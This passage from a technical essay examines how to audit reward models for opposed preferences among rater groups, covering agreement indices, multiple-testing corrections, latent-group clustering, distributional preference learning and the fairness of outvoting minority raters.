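The numerator of the index is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and the denominator is a version of alpha that pairs each group member with an outsider. An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement.

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Latine raters had an index of 1.14. White men had the highest, at 1.26, and Asian women the lowest, at 0.54, which means Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to leniency, because these men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters.

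Different groups stood out in the second dataset Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social-media posts were. The index was slightly raised for raters aged 18 to 30 and for raters from North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. The groups that matter for one task may not matter for another. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a diverse pilot in which many people rate the same items, then using the results to decide whom to recruit. Auditors who run such a pilot can still fix the groups in advance, as long as the audit uses new data.

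The index can't replace the audit, because it doesn't distinguish opposed preferences from preferences that differ only in strength. The table shows the index for three invented cases in which the two responses appear in random order. In the first two, raters follow their own group's view 90% of the time. In the third, the groups favour the same response on every pair, but 95% of the small group chooses it, compared with 55% of the large group.

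| Case | Agreement within the small group | Agreement with outsiders | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed on 30% of pairs | 0.64 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Opposed on 3% of pairs | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Never opposed | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9.0 |

The index is by far the highest for the groups that never oppose each other, and opposition on only 3% of pairs barely changes it. Agreement with outsiders that falls below zero on some subject is a better warning sign. In the first two cases, this agreement would be −0.64 on the opposed pairs alone.

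### Testing many groups at once

Textbook tests assume independent data, which makes it hard to use them to judge whether a high index is due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test, which kept each person's ratings together but shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, so that the "white men" in each shuffle were a random set of people. They recalculated the index after each shuffle and counted how often the random groups scored higher than the real one. If few did, the real group's high index is unlikely to be due to chance. The same shuffle works for group accuracy, and it handles raters who judge many pairs.

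An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no group differs from any other. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at the 0.25% level, so the auditor misses many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. The auditor sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/L$. The $k$ smallest then count as findings. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest exceed 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure yields three findings where Bonferroni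 yields one. If its assumptions hold, on average at most 5% of the findings will be false alarms. In the DICES results, only the index value for white men remained significant after this correction, and the pool contained nine white men.

A significant difference can also be trivial if the sample is large enough. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore call a reward model unreliable only when the p-value is low and the effect is large enough. They altered prompts or responses, for instance by adding typing errors or translating the text, and checked whether each of 26 models became less confident in the correct choice. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models.

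A developer who wants to know whether a repair has helped a minority group could use the paired test from Zang and colleagues, though they didn't study rater groups. The developer scores the group's choices with the old and new models and calculates the difference in predicted probability for each choice. Randomly flipping the signs of those differences many times then shows what chance would produce.

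Their version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also loosens the threshold for tests in families where real effects appear common. If an auditor estimates that half of the tests in a family have no real effect, the thresholds for that family double. The auditor could treat each subject, such as religion, as a family, so that finding reversals for several groups on religion would make it easier to confirm another reversal on that subject.

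No correction can make results reliable for a group with very few raters. Aroyo and colleagues planned for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and race, about ten in each, but Prabhakaran and colleagues counted only two white millennials in the final pool. Agreement within that group therefore depends on a single pair of raters, and many of the 5,356 possible pairs among the 104 raters will be like-minded by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues left combinations of age and race out of their main analysis of DICES for this reason.

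Statisticians often handle small groups with multilevel models, which pull each group's estimate towards the average of related groups. This prevents many false alarms, but the auditor is looking for small groups with truly opposed preferences, and it pulls their estimates towards the majority's too.

### Correcting accuracy for inconsistent raters

A low group accuracy can mean that the model reverses the group's preferences or that its members choose inconsistently. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate the two in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They estimate how consistently each person labels similar items, use this to infer the person's stable opinions, and compare the model's predictions with those opinions. They call these opinions "primary labels", according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

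A simplified version shows what the correction does. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a rater's choice departs from their own stable preference, $s$ the share of stable preferences that the model predicts correctly, and $a$ the measured accuracy. The model matches a choice when it has the preference right and the rater doesn't slip, or when it has the preference wrong and the rater does. So

$$a = s(1-\epsilon) + (1-s)\epsilon, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{a-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

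An auditor can estimate $\epsilon$ by asking some questions twice, because a rater gives the same answer both times with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2$. Take two groups for which the model has the same measured accuracy:

| | Same choice when asked again | $\epsilon$ | Measured accuracy | Accuracy on stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 82% | 0.10 | 66% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 55% | 0.34 | 66% | 100% |

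The model reverses 30% of the first group's stable preferences. The 80/20 example also involves reversed preferences, if raters depart from their group's view only by accident. The model gets all of the second group's preferences right, and only those raters' inconsistency lowers its score for that group.

When raters are very inconsistent, small errors in the repeat rate can change the corrected accuracy substantially. If the second group had repeated its choices 58% of the time instead of 55%, its corrected accuracy would be 90%. A few points of sampling error in the repeat rate could therefore create a false reversal on one pair in ten or hide a real one. Each group also needs its own repeat rate, because applying the first group's rate to the second would give a corrected accuracy of 70% for both.

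The correction can considerably lower the scores of existing systems. Gordon and colleagues found that it reduced performance on detecting toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.73. This score is the chance that a model rates a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The usual test compares a model with one verdict per comment, typically the majority's, which hides every dissenting opinion. Gordon and colleagues removed the noise but kept the stable dissent, so the score fell here even though the correction raised both figures in the table.

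### Predicting a group's choices when few exist

Many pairs will have no minority judgements. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to fill such gaps in data on offensive text. They trained one model to predict how a person would rate a text from a description of them, and another to identify the group the text targets. Together, the models estimate how members of that group would rate the text. A developer can then flag texts where this estimate differs from the majority's rating.

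A model given descriptions of the raters predicted the targeted group's mean rating with an average error of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model without this information. A rater's race, their view on whether toxic posts are a problem, and the kinds of social media they used predicted individual ratings as well as a full set of demographic details did. An audit may therefore not need detailed records, which can make members of a small group identifiable.

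However, an auditor shouldn't score a reward model against predicted choices, because the predictions can be poor for a small group whose views the auditor most needs to know. The error in predicting individual ratings was below 0.66 for conservative raters but above 1.24 for transgender raters and for liberals. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predictions can't replace adequate representation. Predictions are more useful for choosing pairs. If they help the auditor find pairs on which the groups are likely to disagree, minority raters spend more of their time on the 60 choices that matter and less on pairs on which everyone agrees. The auditor still needs real choices to confirm the opposition and score the model, and a sample chosen this way can't show how common opposition is overall.

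### What an audit of seven reward models found

The most extensive comparison of existing reward models with demographic groups' opinions is the one by Elle, with data mostly from the third quarter of 2024. Its main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from people in 60 groups. Elle turned each model's scores for the possible answers into shares that add up to 100% by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The alignment between a model and a group is

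$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two sets of shares}}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

Alignment varied more between models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the model Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B. The order of the groups was more consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). A test put the probability of the groups' ranks differing this much by chance below 0.1%.

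That test treats the seven models as independent, which slightly overstates the evidence. Three of them came from the OpenAssistant project, and two of those differ mainly in size.

A high alignment value also doesn't mean that a model ranks a group's preferred answer first. Suppose 60% of a group chooses the first of two answers. A model that scores the first answer higher by 1 predicts that 73% will choose it, which gives an alignment of 0.87. A model that scores the second answer higher by 0.1 predicts that 47.5% will choose the first, which gives 0.88, even though this model ranks the group's preferred answer second. Elle's results suggest which groups to audit, but finding opposed-group errors would require the steps above.

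Elle also tried to close the gaps by telling the reward model whose opinion to reflect. The prompt either briefly described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member of the group, or included a survey question about group membership with its answer. All three versions changed alignment by a statistically significant amount, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched a group better without the prompt. A plausible reason is that standard preference data doesn't identify the rater, so the models couldn't learn from it how a person's description relates to their choices.

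### Preferences that come from the base model

An audit can show that a reward model contradicts a group without showing why. The mix of raters is a likely cause, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models also get some of their leanings from the language models they are built from.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. In an earlier comparison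 of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings for both base models. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, it took around 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. After that many comparisons, models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both of the others.

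Christian and colleagues tested single words, which are very different from full chatbot responses, and they did not test rater groups. Still, their finding bears on the most natural remedy for an opposed-group error, which is to recruit equal numbers from each group so that the larger one can't outvote the smaller. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences on a pair, their pooled choices favour neither response, so even a slight leaning left over from the base model's training text could decide which one scores higher.

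A developer can check for this by training two reward models on the same choices, each starting from a different base model, and comparing their margins on the opposed pairs. If the sign of the margin changes with the base model, recruiting more raters in the same proportions is unlikely to settle which group's preferred response scores higher.

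## Finding the errors when raters' groups are unknown

An auditor can calculate a reward model's accuracy for each group only if the raters' groups were recorded, and standard preference data don't include them. Even when some traits are recorded, they may not be the ones that divide the raters. If people who like short answers disagree with people who like long ones, recording age and country won't show it. In either case, the auditor has to infer the groups from the raters' choices, and this depends on whether the data link several choices to the same person.

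### What one answer per rater leaves open

In the 80/20 example, 74% of the pooled answers on an opposed pair favor A. A uniform population that prefers A but picks B by mistake 26% of the time would give the same result. A reward model that scores A higher contradicts most of the minority group in the divided population, but nobody's preference in the uniform one. If each rater answers once and anonymously, recruiting more raters gives a more precise estimate of the 74% but doesn't help tell the two populations apart.

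Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it isn't always possible to tell from anonymous choices which response has the higher average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any continuous model of how people choose. It also proves that no M-estimator, a class that covers most practical learning methods, can reliably estimate how much reward margins vary between types of rater, however much anonymous data it has. We therefore can't tell from anonymous choices how large a division is or who is on each side.

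Assumptions about how individuals choose can help detect division among raters whose groups are unknown. Suppose raters choose A over B 74% of the time and B over C 74% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they will choose A over C 89% of the time. But if 80% of the raters rank the responses A, B, C and 20% rank them in reverse, with each group following its own Bradley–Terry model, they will choose A over C only 79% of the time. An analyst who is sure that every individual follows such a model can treat the shortfall as a sign of division. Without that assumption, the shortfall could also come from inattentive raters who all prefer A to C but choose it only 79% of the time.

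### What a second answer adds

Asking each rater about the same pair again distinguishes the two populations, because raters repeat their choice 62% of the time in the uniform population and 82% of the time in the divided one.

This comparison can show that some raters lean towards B. A person who chooses A with probability $c$, where $c$ is at least one half, repeats their choice with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which is never more than $c$. If nobody leaned towards B, the average repeat rate therefore couldn't exceed the pooled share for A. A repeat rate of 82% with a pooled share of 74% means that some raters lean towards B. A lower repeat rate doesn't rule this out. If both groups followed their own view only 70% of the time, the pooled share would be 62% and the repeat rate 58%, even though the groups were opposed.

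Shirali and colleagues turn repeated answers into an estimate of how far raters' reward margins differ. In simplified notation, with $p$ as the pooled share and $\bar m$ as the average margin across raters, their formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{margin}) \approx \frac{P(\text{same person chooses A twice}) - p^2}{\sigma'(\bar m)^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance in people's chances of choosing A. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it into a variance in margins. In the 80/20 example, the same person chooses A twice with probability 0.65, so the numerator is $0.65 - 0.55 = 0.10$. The slope at the average margin of 1.32 is 0.167, so the estimated variance is about 3.7. The true value is 3.1, and the estimate is too high because the formula treats the curve as a straight line.

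Raters don't have to see the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model to jointly predict one person's choices in any two comparisons, then enter the same pair as both comparisons. To identify raters, the dataset therefore needs only an arbitrary number that links each person's records, with no name, age or country. But if nobody repeated a pair, the model has to extrapolate to a case absent from its training data.

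The variance estimate was tested in a small simulation with three equally large types of rater, whose favourite responses lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a scale. Standard DPO favoured responses near 0, although responses near −10 and 10 had the highest average reward. Adding the estimated variance to the DPO formula shifted the trained model's responses towards −10 and 10.

Two answers from each rater on one pair still don't show how large the groups are. A population in which two thirds of people choose A 97% of the time and one third choose it 29% of the time has the same pooled share and repeat rate as the 80/20 example. A third answer could in principle distinguish the two populations, because 58% of raters in the 80/20 example would choose A all three times, compared with 61% in the other. The auditor would need a large sample to detect such a small gap.

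Comparing a person's choices on different pairs is usually more informative than repeating one pair. In the 80/20 example, a rater chooses the majority's response on both of two opposed pairs 65% of the time. This would fall to 55% if each person had fixed but unrelated tastes on the two pairs. Repeating one pair would reveal lasting differences between raters in either case, so only the correlation between choices on different pairs shows that the raters form groups.

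Knowing every rater's type doesn't remove all the difficulties. Suppose a developer collects one choice from each of three types, whose margins in favour of A are 2, 2 and −1. All three choose A about 21% of the time, and all three choose B about 1% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 20 to 1, or $e^3$, where 3 is the sum of the margins. The developer can therefore divide 3 by the number of types to get the average margin, 1, using only the unanimous cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and recovers the best model for average reward must discard every comparison on which the types disagree, and these are the comparisons an auditor most needs. They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model to each type, which also lets an auditor compare the types' rankings.

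### Sorting raters by their choices

If nobody has recorded the types, a developer can estimate them together with the reward models. Statisticians call an unrecorded group a latent variable, and Liu and colleagues name latent-variable modelling among the tools that human feedback requires. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing labels:

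1. Choose the number of groups and start with that many reward models, each different from the others.
2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to all of that rater's choices. Do this for every model, and assign the rater to the one with the highest product.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

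Suppose one model predicts the majority group's choice on each opposed pair with 90% confidence, and another predicts the minority group's choice with the same confidence. For a rater who makes two majority choices and one minority choice, the product of the predicted probabilities is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ under the majority model and 0.009 under the minority model, so the algorithm puts this rater in the majority group. Choices on agreed pairs don't affect the assignment because they multiply both products by the same amount.

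Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets, each with 60 training users simulated by GPT-4 in two equal groups. After the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly. The test was easy because the users in each group followed the same written instructions, the algorithm started with the right number of groups, and neither group was a minority.

For real raters, success depends on how many opposed pairs each person judges. The table uses the 80/20 example and assumes that the two reward models are already correct. This is optimistic, because the algorithm has to learn the models from imperfect assignments.

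| Opposed pairs judged per rater | Minority raters placed in the wrong group | Majority raters among those placed in the minority group | Comparisons needed per rater if 30% of pairs are opposed | If 3% are opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 17 | 167 |

If each rater judges only one pair on which the groups have opposite preferences, nearly a third of the raters assigned to the minority group are majority raters who made an unusual choice. Because the majority group is larger, even a low error rate can make its members a large share of the assigned minority group. When the groups rarely disagree, each rater needs to judge a hundred or more comparisons before the assignments become reliable.

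The algorithm also returns as many groups as the developer requests, whether or not they exist. If every rater chooses the more popular response 74% of the time and judges three pairs, about 17% will choose the less popular one at least twice by chance. The algorithm could put these raters in their own group, even though they would choose like everyone else on new pairs.

A developer should therefore form the groups using one set of pairs and test them on another. If the groups predict their members' choices on the new pairs, the developer can treat them like recorded groups and carry out the audit on those pairs. The same test helps the developer choose the number of groups. In the 80/20 example, when the groups have opposite preferences on 30% of pairs, moving from one reward model to two reduces the average loss on new choices from 0.40 to 0.33. When they have opposite preferences on only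 3%, the loss falls from 0.332 to 0.325, which would be easy to miss in a modest sample.

The algorithm may find a real division among raters that isn't the one that matters, because it searches for whatever split best explains their choices. Length was the most common source of disagreement in the samples that Zhang and colleagues read, so with two groups, the algorithm might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, and scatter a religious minority across both. Adding groups could reveal that minority, but would leave fewer choices for learning each group's reward model.

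### Predicting a spread of scores

Another approach looks for responses that divide raters, without sorting the raters into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they received or whether they were careless. To detect it, they developed distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number.

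In the mean-and-variance version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores.

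A single pair of responses can't determine the spread of their scores, because doubling both the difference in means and the standard deviations leaves the loss unchanged. The model learns the spread from comparisons of each response with several others. If raters prefer a response to poor answers 90% of the time and to good ones 10% of the time, it gets a narrow spread. If those rates are 60% and 40%, it gets a wide spread, because its quality seems to depend on who is judging. Careless judgements of that response would also widen the spread, so a wide spread doesn't prove that raters hold different views.

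To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } s^2}.$$

This was tested on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models were not given the instruction that applied to each comparison.

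| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two kinds of data lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the measure detected the conflict without needing labels for it. But the two versions give very different values for the same data, so an $r^2$ of 0.6 means little unless one can compare it with the value from a similar model trained on other data. The conflict was also between two sets of instructions, and disagreement between groups of raters may be subtler.

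The spread of predicted scores for an individual response was also informative. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. On 32% of these prompts, the categorical model trained on both kinds of data gave the harmful answer a higher mean score than the safe one. When they instead scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted spread, the share fell to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The model had evidently learned to predict wide spreads for answers that were helpful but harmful.

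A wide spread in how raters value each response doesn't show which raters prefer the response the majority rejects, or even that any do. Suppose 80% of raters value A at 1 and B at −1, and the other 20% value them the other way round, so 20% prefer B. Now suppose 60% value A at 1 and B at −1, 20% value both at 1, and 20% value both at −1. The spread for each response is the same as before, but nobody prefers B. To distinguish these populations, the model would need information about how the same rater values both responses.

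Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by using more of what raters report. In training, their mean-and-variance model treats the scores of two responses as more strongly correlated when more raters declare a tie. It also counts a score difference of less than half a point as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the share of raters who gave it. A pair then looks disputed when the means are close and the spreads are wide.

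They also trained a classifier on the 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 to predict how many raters will give each rating. A response counts as divisive if the classifier predicts both many 1s and many 5s. The table shows how well each method detects pairs with strong disagreement, on the same scale as before, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
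| Bradley–Terry, trained on every label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on ratings | not applicable | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model predicted individual choices about as well as an ordinary reward model, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The version with the older loss reached only 53% and 57%. A developer can therefore make a reward model predict variance without losing accuracy, if the loss function is suitable.

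These detection scores are modest. Raters strongly disagree on about 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. If the detector's outputs follow normal distributions, a score of 0.65 means that roughly 30% of the tenth of pairs it ranks highest would be strongly disputed. Checking only those pairs would find disputed ones at twice the rate of a random search, but would miss about four fifths of them. The test sets of 500 pairs contained perhaps 75 strongly disputed ones, so the 0.65 could be off by about 0.07.

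A weak detector can still help a person decide what to read. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. Eight of these were open to several readings, and in another 21, some chatbots complied with the request while others refused. The judge preferred the compliant response in all 21, which suggests a consistent bias on a question that divides people. The developer would still need linked choices to find out whether the people who prefer refusals form a group.

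### Describing the disputed responses in words

An auditor who has found a few thousand comparisons in which the reward model contradicts the rater can't practically read them all, and may want a summary of the patterns in the rejected and chosen responses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) produced one in *SEAL*, using language models that are now out of date. They used the same Anthropic dataset, which has about 160,800 comparisons, and a small reward model from OpenAssistant.

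Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label each text for the presence of 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then regressed the reward scores on these features, with a separate constant for each pair to control for the prompt. The scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. A harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than an otherwise similar harmful one, and an eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than a plain one. Before training on this dataset, the model had scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones.

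After training, the reward model still contradicted the recorded choice on 26% of the pairs, including 8% of all pairs that it had ranked correctly before training. Contradictions were more likely when the rejected response was harmless or eloquent, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative. An auditor could use a list of such features to form hypotheses about what outvoted raters want.

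The list can't show whether such raters exist, because the dataset doesn't link choices to raters. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness as another opinion on each pair. These labels agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had contradicted both times. (GPT-4 Turbo's labels didn't distinguish between the responses on 73% of all pairs, so these rates can only cover the rest.) Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy or ambiguous choices. Some raters may also have consistently wanted something that both models undervalued.

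The method can also use only features that someone listed in advance. If a minority group cared about how a response addressed elders and nobody had listed that feature, the regression would miss it. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels depended on which language model assigned them. Newer work aims to learn the feature descriptions instead. *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025) is about learning interpretable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which cites it, is about expressing a preference model's inferences in natural language. Learned descriptions could name a feature that nobody had thought of, but an auditor would still have to check that each description is true.

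### Testing a group that an algorithm has found

People can easily see a pattern in a model's errors that isn't there. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) measured how often this happens with slice discovery, a family of methods that group a model's errors into clusters, or slices, for a person to interpret. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy.

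Fifteen computer-science students looked at 20 images from each slice and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Johnson and colleagues then collected other images that matched each description. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the same object in general.

| Source of the 20 images | Correct descriptions |
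|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot algorithm | 49% |
| Domino algorithm | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Descriptions that fitted a slice well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms. Three students examined each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices that the algorithms produced.

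Johnson and colleagues attribute the misleading slices to the way the algorithms select images. An algorithm that looks for errors can gather the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. An auditor who looks only at choices the reward model contradicted faces the same risk. Even if 15 of 20 such choices concern religion, the model may still match most raters on religion. The auditor can check this by drawing new comparisons about religion, including those on which the model and the rater agree.

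Even this test can miss an opposed-group error if it combines all raters. In the 80/20 example with opposition only on religion, the model matches 74% of all choices about religion and 90% of choices about everything else. Completely reversing the minority group's preferences on religion therefore lowers accuracy there by only 16 points, less than Johnson and colleagues' 20-point threshold. If the auditor also sorts raters by their choices on other religious questions, the model's accuracy for the smaller group on the new comparisons would be close to 10%.

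Some groups may still be too small to test. Johnson and colleagues had to set aside 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching images for each, even though their dataset was much larger than most collections of human preferences. An auditor who suspects that a few dozen raters form a group may have to recruit more people like them. Asking the suspected members about themselves could show whom to recruit, and would also provide a record of who belongs to the group.

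## Whether the outvoted group is treated unfairly

An audit can show that a reward model contradicts a group of raters on almost every pair where they disagree with everyone else. It can't show that the developer has wronged them. Someone who thinks so might argue as follows:

1. Raters' judgements have some authority over how an AI system behaves.
2. The developer owes equal consideration to everyone the system affects.
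3. Training on pooled choices can leave a consistently opposed group with no influence over the questions in dispute.
4. Therefore, the developer wrongs that group.

The conclusion that the outvoted group is treated unfairly follows only if having no influence is itself a failure of equal consideration. A developer could answer that every rater got equal consideration, because each choice has the same weight in the training loss, and that some raters were outvoted.

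Three cases help to test the argument. In each, 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer the other.

- **Length.** Most raters like short answers, and the rest like long, detailed ones.
- **Student aid.** Most raters slightly prefer college-admissions advice that leaves out the Pell Grant, while low-income students lose a great deal without it.
- **Insults.** Asked for a joke about an ethnic group, most raters choose a harmless one, and the rest choose one that insults the group.

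A reward model trained on these choices would treat the three minorities identically. Few people would say that all three have the same complaint.

### Raters as stand-ins for the developer

Whether raters have authority depends on why the developer asked for their ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, supply evidence about the facts, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

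Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold. Under extension, a rater who disagrees with the developer has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the rater as fairly as a boss can correct an assistant's draft.

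Coyne argues that a company has a strong claim to decide matters of style, because it has property rights in its system and a reputation to protect. This answers the raters' complaint about length. The company can also reject the insulting joke. In the student-aid case, a developer who wants to help every applicant should side with the minority, because the majority has misjudged what the developer wants.

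However, the people affected by the system are mostly users who never rated anything. A low-income student can object that the company built an admissions adviser that overlooks students like her. Her complaint rests on the developer's duty of equal consideration and doesn't depend on the premise about raters' authority. Coyne makes the related point that the developer remains responsible under the extension model.

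A company can't consistently treat raters as both stand-ins and representatives. If it announces that the public decides how its chatbot behaves, but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it appears to give the public a responsibility that it has kept for itself. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers call "agency laundering". The outvoted raters then have the further complaint that the company misled them about what their choices were for.

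### Raters as witnesses

Anthropic's early work on RLHF, published in 2022, comes closer to the evidence model. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter raters by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives conditions under which a crowd is wise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains, it concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how anyone votes. Each voter must have the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ must exceed one half, and whether one voter is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is then

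$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, the same formula makes a larger crowd more reliably wrong.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority is right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

An opposed pair is a sign that the theorem's conditions don't hold. If every rater had the same better-than-even chance of being right, large samples from both groups would favour the same response. If one response is correct and the groups favour different ones, the members of one group must be right less than half the time on that pair. The theorem doesn't identify which group that is, and a group's size isn't evidence either way.

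The student-aid case shows how the smaller group can be the better witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry reports the objection that information in modern societies is segmented, so that people of one class, religion or region know things that others don't. Suppose the question is which answer better serves the students who will use the chatbot. High-income raters, to whom the grant looks like clutter, get this right 35% of the time, and low-income raters get it right 90% of the time. In a pool of 800 high-income and 200 low-income raters, the average is

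$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.46,$$

and the majority of all 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of being right. A panel of five low-income raters would be right 99% of the time.

Even when both groups do better than chance, a majority vote ignores evidence about how accurate each rater is. A choice by someone who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the chosen answer. When five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time agree, their choices together give odds of only $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1.

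These figures rest on the assumption that all the raters are answering the same question. If each rater reports which answer is better for them personally, the high-income raters aren't mistaken, since the shorter answer does suit them slightly better. Coyne observes that instructions to judge whether a reply is "helpful" leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. Asking raters which answer is better for the student who sent the prompt might help more than hiring more raters.

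Adding more raters also can't correct an error with a shared source. Even raters who never speak to each other read the same instructions, and instructions that favour brevity could push all of them to drop the grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which a very large group is right only as often as the shared conditions favour the truth. If instructions mislead raters on one task in ten, even a million raters can't reliably be right on more than 90% of tasks.

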